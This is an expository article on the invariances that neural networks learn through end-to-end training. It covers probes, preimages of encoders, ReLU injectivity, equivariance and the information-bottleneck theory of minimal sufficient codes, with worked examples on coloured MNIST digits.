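# Invariances learned by end-to-end training: what a neural network discards and why that is hard to describe

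## Representations, tasks and what it means to discard a feature

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, through a series of intermediate results. Each intermediate result is a list of numbers, which researchers call a representation of the input, or its code. An invariance of the network is a kind of change to the input that leaves the code unchanged. For instance, a face-recognition network may compute nearly the same code for one person photographed from the left and from the right. Engineers build some invariances into a network by design, but many others arise during training without anyone specifying or recording them. Researchers who study learned invariances try to determine which differences between inputs a network discards, and how to identify them.

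### From input to answer

A network consists of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Cutting the network at a chosen layer divides it into two parts. The encoder, Φ, computes the code z = Φ(x) from an input x, and the readout, Ψ, computes the output from the code, so the whole network is f(x) = Ψ(Φ(x)). The investigator chooses where to cut, and the choice matters because the same feature may be clearly present in the code of an early layer but missing from that of a late one.

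Training changes the weights in those sums. It requires inputs with known answers and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. For classification, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, compare the weights to knobs. The training procedure computes how much the loss would change if each knob were turned up slightly, then turns each knob a little in the direction that lowers the loss. These rates of change together form the gradient. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute all of them in one pass from the output back to the input. The procedure repeats with new batches of examples until the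 loss stops falling. *The New Associationism* (2026) notes that this method, called gradient descent, is still the standard way to learn from labelled examples.

Training of this kind is end-to-end: one loss, measured at the output, adjusts every layer at once, and no layer in between has a target of its own. The chain rule makes the consequence for the encoder visible. If θ stands for the encoder's weights and L for the loss, then

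∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂z) · (∂z/∂θ),

so the loss bears on the encoder only through ∂L/∂z, the effect of small changes in the code. Where some detail of the input makes no difference to the answer, the loss contains no reward for preserving it. It contains no explicit penalty for preserving it either.

Other ways of building an encoder make it clearer what the encoder keeps. Engineers long designed feature extractors by hand, and an engineer who converts every image to greyscale knows that the colour is gone. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe a later scheme that trained the layers one at a time, each to reconstruct the activity of the layer below, and then tuned the whole stack on labels. They note that such layers may well extract structure that is irrelevant to the final classification, as one would expect from training them to reconstruct.

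A classifier needs some invariances. Two photographs of a Samoyed, a white, wolf-like dog, can differ in nearly every pixel if the pose and surroundings differ, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds can have very similar pixel values. The output has to be insensitive to the large difference and sensitive to the small one. LeCun and colleagues call this the selectivity–invariance dilemma, and they describe higher layers as amplifying what matters for discrimination and suppressing irrelevant variation. This is plausible as a general picture, but how completely a given network has removed a given variation has to be measured.

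### Digits in random colours

Photographs vary in too many ways for anyone to say exactly which variations matter to a task, so experimenters often use artificial data. MNIST is a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) uses ColorMNIST, a version in which the ink and the background have random colours, independent of each other. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are a long-established type of network for images.) The task is to name the digit, and knowing the colours never helps, because a 7 or any other digit may be red on blue or yellow on green.

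The randomness is essential, because in other datasets with nearly the same name, colour depends on the digit. In the coloured MNIST of *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020), each digit has its own typical colour in the training images, so colour carries information about the answer during training. A classifier can then use colour instead of shape, and keeping colour helps it lower the loss.

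On the random version, Rombach and colleagues trained SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, and examined the code of a late layer at 20 checkpoints over 40,000 training steps. An auxiliary model combined the code with a second set of numbers, which represents whatever the code leaves out, into a full description of an image. To estimate how much of each attribute's variation the code accounts for, they held the second set fixed, let the code range over many images, and measured how much the attribute then varied as a share of its total variation. Before training, the code mostly reflected the background colour, as expected, since colour sits directly in the pixel values and background pixels outnumber ink pixels. After 4,000 steps the code still accounted for 38.44% of the variation in background colour and only 2.57% of the variation in digit class. By 36,000 steps the figures were 2.76%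 and 36.08%. The reversal came between steps 10,000 and 15,000, when the network began to learn the task. The percentages depend on the auxiliary models behind the estimate, so the reversal is more informative than the exact values. Rombach and colleagues point out that the network could instead have retained the colour and separated the digit classes in its last layer.

The same paper poses the question of how to study such losses in the case of learned invariances. Its introduction gives two obstacles to interpreting a code. Networks spread a single concept over many neurons, which makes it hard to attach a meaning to any one of them. End-to-end training also makes the code invariant to features irrelevant to the goal, so to understand what it has abstracted away, "we essentially need to portray features that have been discarded". An investigator who wants to know how a network represents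 the shape of a 7 can look for it in z. But if the ink colour has been discarded, z alone does not even reveal that the images had colours, so portraying the missing feature requires knowledge of the inputs.

### Measuring what a code holds

Ink colour and background colour are nuisances in this task, which means they affect the input but carry no information about the answer. Whether a variable is a nuisance depends on the task. If the task were to name the ink colour, the identity of the digit would be a nuisance.

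"Information" has an exact meaning in that definition. The mutual information of two variables, I(a;b), is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a variable with N equally likely values has log₂ N bits of uncertainty. Suppose the ink has one of eight equally likely colours, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. A code that reveals the exact colour has I(z; ink) = 3. A code that only separates four warm colours from four cool ones leaves four possibilities, or 2 bits, so I(z; ink) = 3 − 2 = 1. If the code is the same whatever the ink, I(z; ink) = 0. The colour is a nuisance because I(ink; digit) = 0, regardless of how much information about the colour the code holds.

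Bengio and colleagues observe that a label for one of N categories conveys at most log₂ N bits on average, or about 3.3 bits for ten digits. A colour image of 28 by 28 pixels contains 2,352 numbers, which take up 18,816 bits at the usual 8 bits per number. Much of that storage is redundant, but a perfect classifier still needs only a tiny part of the information that reaches its encoder. This does not mean that the encoder must discard the rest.

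Mutual information is difficult to estimate for codes with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so researchers usually use a cruder tool called a probe. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a chosen feature from the code while the network stays fixed. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020), for example, trained a single linear layer on the activations of a frozen network to predict the shape, texture or colour of the pictured object. For the coloured digits, a probe would predict which of the eight ink colours was used from z, and random guessing would score 12.5%. A score well above that on new images shows that the code holds information about the ink.

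A low score is harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, points out that the feature may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it. A more powerful probe is less likely to miss the feature, but it can fit accidental patterns in a limited set of examples. One of the checks the survey recommends is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones.

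A decoder maps in the opposite direction to an encoder, from a code to an input such as an image. (Hermann and Lampinen instead use the word for their probes.) An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce the input, so its code has to retain whatever the reconstruction needs. Rombach and colleagues trained one on ColorMNIST that compresses each image into 64 numbers, which have to represent the colours as well as the digit.

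Decoders can recover information from unlikely places, and *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) contains an example.

In one experiment, researchers changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to green and to blue, and passed each version through AlexNet, an early image classifier. A decoder recovered the colour precisely from the last layer or, equivalently, from the predicted class probabilities, because the small probabilities on the wrong classes carry information that the winning label lacks. Colour was not a nuisance for AlexNet, since it helps to tell many objects apart, but the experiment shows that a feature can remain in the output probabilities even when the predicted label does not reveal it.

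### Discarded, suppressed and unused

To say that a network "ignores" colour can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about learned invariances comes from running them together.

A feature is *discarded* if nobody can recover it from the code z by any means. A red 7 and the same 7 in green produce the same z, and I(z; ink) = 0. No later layer can recover the colour, because the readout receives only z.

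A feature is *suppressed* if it is recoverable but weak. For example, a probe might identify the ink colour of 40% of new digits, which is far better than guessing but far below the accuracy of the same kind of probe before training. Hermann and Lampinen found this pattern when they trained networks to classify the shape, texture or colour of images in which all three varied independently. The two attributes a network was not trained to classify could still be read from its upper layers above chance, but less accurately than from those of an untrained network. A feature can also be weak relative to another. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) analyses a simple linear network with two concepts, shape and colour. In its equations, a concept's growth in the code depends on its strength in both the inputs and the targets, so if the targets did not reflect colour,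 colour would stay at its initial size while shape outgrew it.

A feature is *unused* if it is recoverable but has no effect on the output. For example, a probe may read the ink colour correctly every time, yet changing that part of z from red to green leaves the digit scores the same. A probe cannot establish that a feature is unused, because that requires intervening on the code. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 study that deleted properties from codes and measured the change in behaviour. The study found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task. Barez and colleagues caution that deletion can also mislead, because behaviour may stay the same if the network holds the information in a second place.

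The distinction matters in practice for modern systems. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models, which take in both images and text, an image of a scene and asked whether it contained, say, a blue sphere. Linear probes on the hidden layers recovered nearly every attribute of the scene almost perfectly, including the colours of background objects not mentioned in the question. The material and size of the sphere were also recoverable from the scores that the models gave to other possible answer words, so these attributes affected the output even where they did not change the "yes" or "no".

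The classification also depends on which layer the investigator examines. If SqueezeNet had kept colour until its last layer and dropped it there, colour would have been unused in the code that Rombach and colleagues examined, but discarded in the next layer's output. A feature can be both suppressed and unused, because it is suppressed if the code represents it weakly and unused if the readout ignores it.

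Experiments on coloured digits show how hard it can be to tell whether a feature has been removed, suppressed or left unused. *Through a Steerable Lens* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on randomly coloured digits quickly learns to ignore colour: when the experimenters used the classifier's gradients to change an image step by step towards another digit, the colour channels stayed essentially unchanged. This is good evidence that the output is insensitive to colour, but it does not show whether colour is gone from the hidden layers or remains there unused. The 2.76% of background-colour variation that Rombach and colleagues measured late in training may be a faint trace of the colour, which would make the colour suppressed, or an estimation error around a true value of zero.

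## Inputs that share one code: invariance as a many-to-one map

Since later layers receive only the code, a complete account of what an encoder discards would list which inputs share which codes. The set of all inputs with a given code z is the *preimage* of z:

Φ⁻¹(z) = {x : Φ(x) = z}.

Every input has exactly one code, so the preimages divide the space of inputs into groups that do not overlap. An encoder is *injective* if each group contains a single input. It is invariant to a change that turns x into x′ if both are in the same group. If a network has discarded ink colour, a red 7 is in the same group as the same 7 in every other ink. These definitions depend only on which inputs share a code, so doubling every number in z leaves the groups unchanged.

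### From one layer to the final decision

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish three preimages of an input x. The layer preimage contains the inputs with the same code as x at a chosen layer, the score preimage those with the same output scores, and the decision preimage those with the same highest-scoring class. Suppose a classifier gives x the scores 2, 1 and 0 for three classes. Another input is in the score preimage only if it gets exactly these scores, but it is in the decision preimage whenever the first class scores highest, as with 9, 1 and 0. Class probabilities distinguish slightly fewer inputs than scores do, because they depend only on the differences between scores, so 5, 4 and 3 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0.

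The layer preimage lies inside the score preimage, which lies inside the decision preimage, because two inputs with equal codes at one layer produce equal results at every later layer, through to the output. A layer can merge groups that the previous layer kept apart, but it cannot split a group. This argument requires the code to include everything that the later layers receive. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a copy of earlier activity past some of the layers, so the code at the cut has to include that copy.

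The converse does not hold. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) point out in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* that a whole network can be invariant to a change even though its early layers are not. This happens, for example, when the code still holds the ink colour but the readout does not use it.

### What a linear map loses

The smallest useful example takes three numbers and returns two:

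(a, b, c) → (a, b + c).

The inputs a, b and c could be the brightness of three pixels, with b and c next to each other. Then (5, 2, 7) and (5, 6, 3) both have the code (5, 9). Adding any amount t to b and subtracting it from c leaves b + c unchanged, so the preimage of (5, 9) is the line of points (5, 2 + t, 7 − t). The directions that a linear map sends to zero form its *null space*. Here the null space is one-dimensional, with direction (0, 1, −1), and moving along it changes b − c, the contrast between the two neighbours.

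The encoder keeps some information about both b and c but loses their difference. Suppose that a, b and c vary independently and that b and c follow normal distributions with the same spread. The sum b + c is then independent of the difference b − c, so I(z; b − c) = 0. But the sum still carries half a bit about b and half a bit about c, so a probe for either would beat guessing. An investigator who ran only those two probes would conclude that the code represents both pixels weakly, and would miss that b − c is completely lost. That difference is simple to describe, but in a layer with thousands of inputs, a null direction is usually a weighted mixture of all of them that nobody would have thought to name.

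The null space depends only on the encoder, but the information lost also depends on the data. If b and c are always equal, b − c is always zero and the code determines the input. If b varies much more than c, the sum gives a fair estimate of b, and therefore of b − c.

### Counting dimensions

A linear map from n numbers to m numbers, with m smaller than n, has a null space of at least n − m dimensions. A similar count works for networks, because near a typical input a network behaves almost like a linear map. That map is the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which each number in the code changes with each number in the input. At a *regular point*, where J has full rank m, the preimage is locally a smooth surface of n − m dimensions.

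A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reduces these to 2,048 before its last layer. At regular points, where the Jacobian J has full rank, the set of images that share a code therefore has 150,528 − 2,048 = 148,480 dimensions. Where J has lower rank, its null space is larger.

*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (2022) describes how to explore such a surface. One starts at an input and keeps moving in directions that J sends to zero, recomputing J along the way. The path stays inside the preimage, which may also have pieces that no such path reaches. ReLUs are functions that replace negative values with zero. A network built from them divides the input space into flat-sided regions and is exactly linear inside each. *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024) notes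 that the output's sensitivity to each direction is constant within a region, so the null directions are also constant there, but they can change at the border.

Counting bits leads to the same conclusion without calculus. At 8 bits per number, the image takes 1,204,224 bits, while the code's 2,048 numbers take 65,536 bits at 32 bits each. There are far more possible images than possible codes, so some images must share a code.

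Both counts cover every possible array of pixels, and almost all of these look like noise. Photographs are a tiny fraction of them, so an encoder could merge vast numbers of arrays and still give every photograph its own code. But a large code does not guarantee that the input can be recovered. Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, studied a layer of ResNet-50 with over 369,000 outputs for images of 268,203 numbers. He started from random pixels and adjusted them by gradient descent until their code came close to that of a photograph. With an untrained network, the result at this layer did not resemble the photograph. At an earlier layer, the generated image's code moved steadily closer to the photograph's code while the image itself moved further from the photograph. Very different images evidently had nearly the same code, even though the layer was large enough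 to keep them distinct.

### How ReLU and pooling merge inputs

A single layer can merge nothing at one input, a half-line of inputs at another and a whole region at a third. Suppose a layer applies ReLU to each of two numbers. Only (3, 2) becomes (3, 2). The inputs (3, −1) and (3, −4) both become (3, 0), and the preimage of (3, 0) is a half-line because the first number must be 3 and the second can be anything up to zero. The preimage of (0, 0) is an entire quadrant of the plane.

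*Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) describes in general form which inputs a layer y = ReLU(Ax + b) maps to the same output. This set of inputs is the output's preimage. Each positive output gives an equation that x must satisfy, while each zero output gives only an inequality, that the corresponding entry of Ax + b is not positive. If x has n entries and the positive outputs give n independent equations, the preimage is a single point. With fewer equations, x can usually still vary, and the inequalities determine whether the preimage is bounded. Behrmann and colleagues trained a network with 3,500 first-layer units on MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels. Digits that produced fewer than 723 positive outputs had unbounded preimages. Between 723 and 784, some preimages were bounded and others were not. From 784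 upwards, the equations could be expected to determine the image uniquely.

Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) proved in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* that a ReLU layer that takes n numbers needs at least 2n outputs to merge no inputs. The reason is easiest to see without the constant b. A weighted sum that is positive for x is negative for −x, so the outputs that are active for one are inactive for the other, and each of the two needs n active outputs. Listing ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) side by side reaches this minimum, since subtracting the second list from the first gives back x.

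A layer with random weights needs many more outputs to be injective. Xie (2026) proved in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* that, for large layers, the chance of injectivity jumps from nearly zero to nearly one at a particular ratio of outputs to inputs. The ratio lies between 4 and 7, and numerical calculation puts it near 6.7. About half the outputs are active for a typical input, but injectivity requires at least n active outputs for every input, even the least favourable. For 784 pixels the ratio implies about 5,250 outputs, compared with 1,568 for the design with two outputs per pixel.

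These widths guarantee injectivity for every possible input, but a narrower layer can still be injective on the inputs that occur. For instance, ReLU merges nothing if all its inputs are positive. In *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024) treat injectivity as a joint property of the weights, the constant term and the range of the data, and offer numerical methods for estimating how large the constant can be before the guarantee fails. Some complete trained networks provably merge none of their possible inputs.

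Pooling layers also merge inputs, because they replace each small block of neighbouring values with a single number. Average pooling repeats the linear example, keeping the sum of a block and dropping the differences within it. Max pooling keeps only the largest value, so the blocks (9, 1, 4, 2) and (2, 9, 0, 3) both become 9. Ignoring the position of the largest value makes the network tolerant of small shifts. Yet *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations* (Bruna, 2013) reports experiments on MNIST and image patches in which an algorithm recovered the input from the output of pooling layers. Although pooling discards position within each block, the layer as a whole can discard much less about the input, because its blocks summarise many different weighted sums of that input, and each sum constrains it differently.

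### Invariance, equivariance and robustness

A code can also change in a predictable way when the input changes. If shifting an image to the right shifts the pattern of activity to the right, the layer is *equivariant* to shifts. An encoder Φ is equivariant to a transformation g if Φ(gx) = gΦ(x), where the g on the right stands for the corresponding change to the code. Invariance is the special case in which the code does not change, so Φ(gx) = Φ(x). A code that shifts with the image keeps information about the object's position that a shift-invariant code discards.

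*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) measures equivariance and invariance separately by comparing the activity an image produces before and after a slight rotation, shift and rescaling. The equivariance score is high if a linear map can relate the two patterns of activity. The invariance score is high only if the patterns also line up without such a map. Both scores approach 1 when the activity does not change. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, equivariance was about 0.95 in early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to about 0.34. Even the deepest layer was far from invariant to these mild transformations. Training on transformed images raised both scores in the deeper layers, so the two properties do not simply trade off.

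In networks that label every pixel of an image, Lin and colleagues found that equivariance recovered in the later layers. This need not conflict with the rule that merging only grows with depth, because the score captures only linear relations, and a relation that was nonlinear in an earlier layer may become linear in a later one.

Robustness and invariance are different properties, and neither implies the other. An encoder is robust at x if every sufficiently small change to x moves the code by no more than some small distance ε. It is invariant to a particular change, which may be large, if that change leaves the code exactly the same. The map (a, b, c) → (1000a, b + c) is invariant to equal and opposite changes in b and c of any size, but changing a by 0.001 moves the code by 1. Dividing every input by 1,000 is very robust, but it gives no two different inputs the same code.

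Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, shows how close a one-to-one function can be to a many-to-one function in practice. It sends −1 and −4 to −0.01 and −0.04, which are different but much closer together. Behrmann and colleagues describe such functions as merely swapping invariance for robustness. A negative input is recoverable in principle, but a small error in its code becomes a hundred times larger in the reconstruction.

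### Invariance to a group of transformations

The mathematics of invariance is simplest when the transformations form a group, meaning that combining or undoing them always gives another transformation in the set. The four rotations of an image by multiples of 90 degrees are an example. Applying every member of the group to one input produces its *orbit*, here the image in its four orientations. *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013) observes that two orbits with one point in common are identical. Orbits therefore divide the input space into non-overlapping sets, as preimages do, and the preimages of an encoder with ideal rotation invariance would be the orbits.

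The logician Walter Pitts and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch worked out how to build such an invariance long before anyone trained deep networks. Pitts and McCulloch (1947), in *How We Know Universals*, asked how a nervous system could recognise a chord at any pitch or a shape at any size. They proposed taking any numerical measurement f, applying it to every transformed version of the input, and averaging the results:

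F(x) = (1/N) Σ f(Tx), summed over all N transformations T in the group.

If the input arrives already transformed, the sum contains the same terms in a different order, so F does not change.

A single average over a group may give the same value to inputs that no transformation in the group connects. Take lists of three numbers, let the group consist of the three cyclic shifts, and let f multiply the first number by the second. The average for (1, 2, 3) is (2 + 6 + 3)/3 = 11/3. Its shifted version (3, 1, 2) has the same average, but so does (3, 2, 1), which no cyclic shift can produce from (1, 2, 3). Squaring the first number before multiplying separates the two lists, with averages of 23/3 for (1, 2, 3) and 25/3 for (3, 2, 1). Pitts and McCulloch accordingly noted that characterising a figure completely takes a whole family of such averages. Dehghani (2026) warns in *Neural Logic, Invariance,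 and the Retina* that averaging can remove information that is not a nuisance for the task.

Pitts and McCulloch added that the invariant description need not resemble the figure. In one of their illustrations, a sheet of cells responds only to corners while a square grows and shrinks. The corners trace four spokes from a centre, and this cross-like pattern would represent a square of any size.

### Learned invariance that follows no group

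Under group invariance, the same transformations leave the code unchanged for every input. Ordinary training does not require this, and the null directions of a ReLU network differ from one linear region to the next. A change that does not affect the code of one photograph may alter the code of another, so in general no list of transformations describes the preimages.

A network can fail to learn full invariance to a group of transformations even when an experimenter tries to teach it. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) compared two small networks on digits in four orientations. One had rotation invariance built into its weights, and the other was an ordinary network that saw randomly rotated digits during training. Their accuracies were nearly equal, at 94.6% and 94.0%. When an image was rotated, the first network's scores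 did not change, while the second network's scores had an average squared change of 98.6 on the study's measure. In the second network's last hidden layer, different orientations of one digit lay far apart. The network had learned separate features for each orientation and attached the same label to them, so its decision was mostly invariant even though its code was not. Adding a penalty on changes in the scores reduced the average squared change to 0.02 but also lowered accuracy to 87.9%. Moskalev and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to a side effect of the penalty, which makes the network less sensitive to all input changes.

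They also found that learned invariance deteriorated when the inputs no longer resembled the training data. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025), however, reports that two-layer networks trained on MNIST did not become significantly less invariant on a completely different dataset. Such stability should be interpreted cautiously because, as Kvinge and colleagues note, a network may respond weakly to everything when inputs are far from its training data. In their measurements, networks with random weights could be more invariant than trained ones.

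### Approximate invariance and the choice of tolerance

Measured codes rarely coincide to the last decimal place. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) notes that some researchers use "invariant" to mean only "not changing very much". To make the looser sense precise, one chooses a tolerance ε and counts the encoder as invariant at x to a change v if

‖Φ(x + v) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ ε,

where the bars denote length. For small v the difference is approximately Jv, and its squared length is vᵀJᵀJv. Directions in the null space of J have no effect to first order, and other directions have effects of every size.

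Suppose J scales four perpendicular input directions by factors of 10, 1, 0.01 and 0. For a step of length 1, the encoder is invariant in one of these directions if the tolerance is 0.001, two if it is 0.1, and three if it is 2.

Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, analysed how the final output of a vision transformer, an image network that divides its input into patches, depends on the features at an intermediate layer. A typical model has 257 × 768 = 197,376 of these features. In a model that estimates the distance of every point in a photograph, 20 directions in the feature space accounted for about 96% of the output's total sensitivity. Because the output has about 50,000 values, at least about 147,000 directions must have exactly no first-order effect on it. If the remaining 4% of the sensitivity is neglected,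 nearly all 197,376 directions count as invariant. For the summary code of DINOv2, another vision transformer, the top 20 directions covered only a third of the sensitivity, so treating the other directions as invariant would ignore most of it.

The tolerance must also be set relative to the scale of the codes. Multiplying a code by 100 and dividing the next layer's weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged but makes every difference between codes 100 times larger. Kvinge and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the typical distance between the codes of different inputs. Even with this correction, whether pretrained networks appeared more invariant than networks trained from scratch depended on how they measured distance.

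Later layers can also undo an approximate invariance, but not an exact one. If a change to the input moves the code by 0.01, a later layer can multiply that difference by 1,000. A feature whose effect is below the tolerance at one layer is therefore at most suppressed, and may still have a large effect in later layers.

The Jacobian describes only the immediate surroundings of one input, and Bond and colleagues caution that it does not compare distant points. The function Φ(x) = x² shows two ways it can mislead. At x = 0 the derivative is zero, although any step away from zero changes the code. At x = 3 the derivative is 6, so the function looks sensitive to every change, but x = −3 has the same code.

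## What the best representation for a task would leave out

An encoder's preimages show which differences between inputs it drops, but not which ones it should drop. In information theory, the best code for a task keeps all the input's information about the answer and as little else as possible. Such a code is provably invariant to nuisances. The claim that ordinary training produces such codes is empirical, and researchers have disputed it since 2017.

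### Sufficient and minimal codes

Let y be the task's answer. The code z of an input x is *sufficient* if I(z;y) = I(x;y), meaning the code keeps all the information the input has about the answer. A sufficient code is *minimal* if no other sufficient code has a smaller I(z;x).

In the earlier example of randomly coloured digits, the ten digits are equally likely, and so are the eight inks. If every image shows its digit clearly, then I(x;y) = log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A code that takes one value per digit is sufficient and minimal. A code that also records the ink is still sufficient, but it holds 6.32 bits about the image.

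When the input leaves some doubt about the answer, the minimal code is the list of probabilities p(y|x) rather than a single label, as Domb (2026) proves in *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal*. Two inputs therefore belong in the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for the answers. One example in the paper has four equally likely inputs and two answers. The probability that the answer is 1 is 0.9 for two of the inputs and 0.1 for the other two. The minimal code merges the inputs within each pair, so it holds 1 bit about the input. Only 0.53 bits of this are information about the answer, but no sufficient code can hold less than 1 bit. The ideal code for a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 also records the odds, so it differs from the code for a clear 7.

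### A limit on nuisances

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, connected minimality to invariance with an inequality. Let n be a nuisance, so that I(n;y) = 0, and suppose that n affects the code only through the input. If z is sufficient, then

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

The proof needs two standard facts. Processing an input cannot add information, so the code cannot hold more about the pair (y, n) than it holds about x. The chain rule splits the information about a pair into the information about n and the information about y that remains to be gained once n is known. Together they give

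I(z;n) + I(z;y|n) = I(z;y,n) ≤ I(z;x).

Now write H for uncertainty in bits. Because n alone reveals nothing about y, H(y|n) = H(y), and therefore

I(z;y|n) = H(y) − H(y|z,n) ≥ H(y) − H(y|z) = I(z;y).

The middle step holds because knowing n as well as z cannot increase the average uncertainty about y. Since z is sufficient, I(z;y) = I(x;y), and subtracting this quantity from both sides gives the result.

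For the coloured digits, a sufficient code that holds 5 bits about the image can hold at most 5 − 3.32 = 1.68 bits about the ink. The ink has 3 bits of uncertainty, so the code must lose at least 1.32 of them. The limit applies to all nuisances jointly, provided that together they carry no information about the digit. A code that uses all 1.68 bits for the ink therefore has none left for the background. The inequality is restrictive only when the code holds little information. A code of 64 numbers of 32 bits each can hold up to 2,048 bits, and the inequality then allows more than 2,044 bits about nuisances.

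Achille and Soatto also proved a converse. If the input determines the answer, then every sufficient code contains exactly I(z;x) − I(x;y) bits of information about some nuisance. A sufficient code is therefore free of every nuisance if and only if it is minimal. The nuisance in this proof is a mathematical construction that contains everything about the input that the answer leaves open, so the surplus bits in a real code need not correspond to ink colour or any other named feature.

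### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek turned the search for such codes into an optimisation problem in 1999, which they called the *information bottleneck*. In the form that Achille and Soatto use, the encoder minimises

H(y|z) + β I(z;x).

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the code is known. The second is β times the number of bits the code holds about the input. The best code minimizes their sum. With β = 0.1, the sum is 0.33 for a code that records only the digit, 0.63 for one that records the digit and the ink, and 3.32 for one that is the same for every image, so the digit code is best. If β rises to 2, the sum for the digit code rises to 6.64 and the constant code becomes the best, although it is useless for the task. A small β removes nuisances, while a large one also removes relevant information.

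Domb states what an optimal encoder ignores. Suppose that a change T to the input never alters the probabilities of the answers, so that p(y|T(x)) = p(y|x) for every x. Then the optimal encoder treats x and T(x) identically, at every price. The reason lies in the form of the solution. An optimal encoder may be random, in which case it assigns x to the code z with a probability proportional to

p(z) · exp(−D/β),

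where D measures how far the answer probabilities given z are from those given x. The input enters this formula only through p(y|x), so inputs that agree on p(y|x) have the same distribution of codes. Domb presents this as part of a synthesis of known results.

These changes need not form a group, so the result fits the irregular preimages of trained networks better than the theory of orbits does. But it is incomplete, because p(y|x) is defined only for inputs that can occur. If every 7 in the data is blue, the data do not determine how the optimal encoder should treat a red 7.

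### What could push a network towards a minimal code

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, equals H(y|z) plus a penalty for a readout that does not make the best use of the code z. It does not penalize I(z;x), so if training still favours codes with lower I(z;x), the cause must be something other than cross-entropy.

Achille and Soatto point to noise and narrow layers as ways to limit information about nuisances. If a layer z₁ feeds a layer z₂ through a connection that can pass only 4 bits, and z₂ is still sufficient for the digit, then z₂ can hold at most 0.68 bits about nuisances. Pooling restricts the connection by reducing the number of values. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, restricts it by adding noise. The sufficiency condition matters because a narrow layer could also lose information about the digit.

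They also trained a network to predict 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces while explicitly penalizing the information that its weights held about the training set. In their theory, this also limits the information in the code. A second network then generated faces from the codes. As the penalty grew, the generated faces kept the original's hair colour, sex and expression, but their backgrounds and hairstyles became increasingly random. The second network fills in whatever the code lacks, so these pictures illustrate the effect without measuring it.

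The randomness of ordinary training may be enough on its own to make a network discard irrelevant information. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, tested this with a task in which the irrelevant variable is easy to identify. The network receives the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of two targets, one on the left and one on the right. It must choose the side whose target matches the board's dominant colour. Since the target colours swap sides at random, the dominant colour alone reveals nothing about the correct side, which makes it a nuisance by definition. But the network needs it to solve the task, so an early layer has to keep it. Only a layer that already represents the correct side can safely drop it.

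To estimate what each layer held, Kleinman and colleagues trained a probe on its code and subtracted the probe's loss from the initial uncertainty. They call the result usable information, which is a lower bound on the mutual information. After training, the last hidden layer of a small network held 1 bit about the side and approximately zero about the colour. In a harder version with ten colours and ten directions, colour and direction each carried 3.32 bits, and the usable colour information in the last layer was close to zero.

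When the experimenters trained the networks to report the colour before training them on the direction task, the final codes were not minimal. The direction task and its loss were the same as before, so neither enforces minimality. Kleinman and colleagues attribute the smaller codes to random starting weights combined with gradient descent on small batches and a high learning rate.

### When I(z;x) cannot change

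The inequality depends on I(z;x), and in most networks training does not change this quantity. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) explains why. Suppose there are 4,096 equally likely inputs and the network is deterministic, so an input always produces the same code. As long as no two inputs share a code, the code identifies the input, and I(z;x) = log₂ 4096 = 12 bits whatever the weights are. Networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, keep the inputs distinct for almost every choice of weights. Even a layer of three neurons can do this, because codes that differ only in a distant decimal place are still distinct.

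If the input varies continuously, I(z;x) is typically infinite, because a single real number can carry unlimited information. ReLU can map different inputs to exactly the same output, so with a finite set of inputs I(z;x) can fall. But it falls only in jumps, and between them its gradient is zero, which gives gradient descent no direction in which to reduce it.

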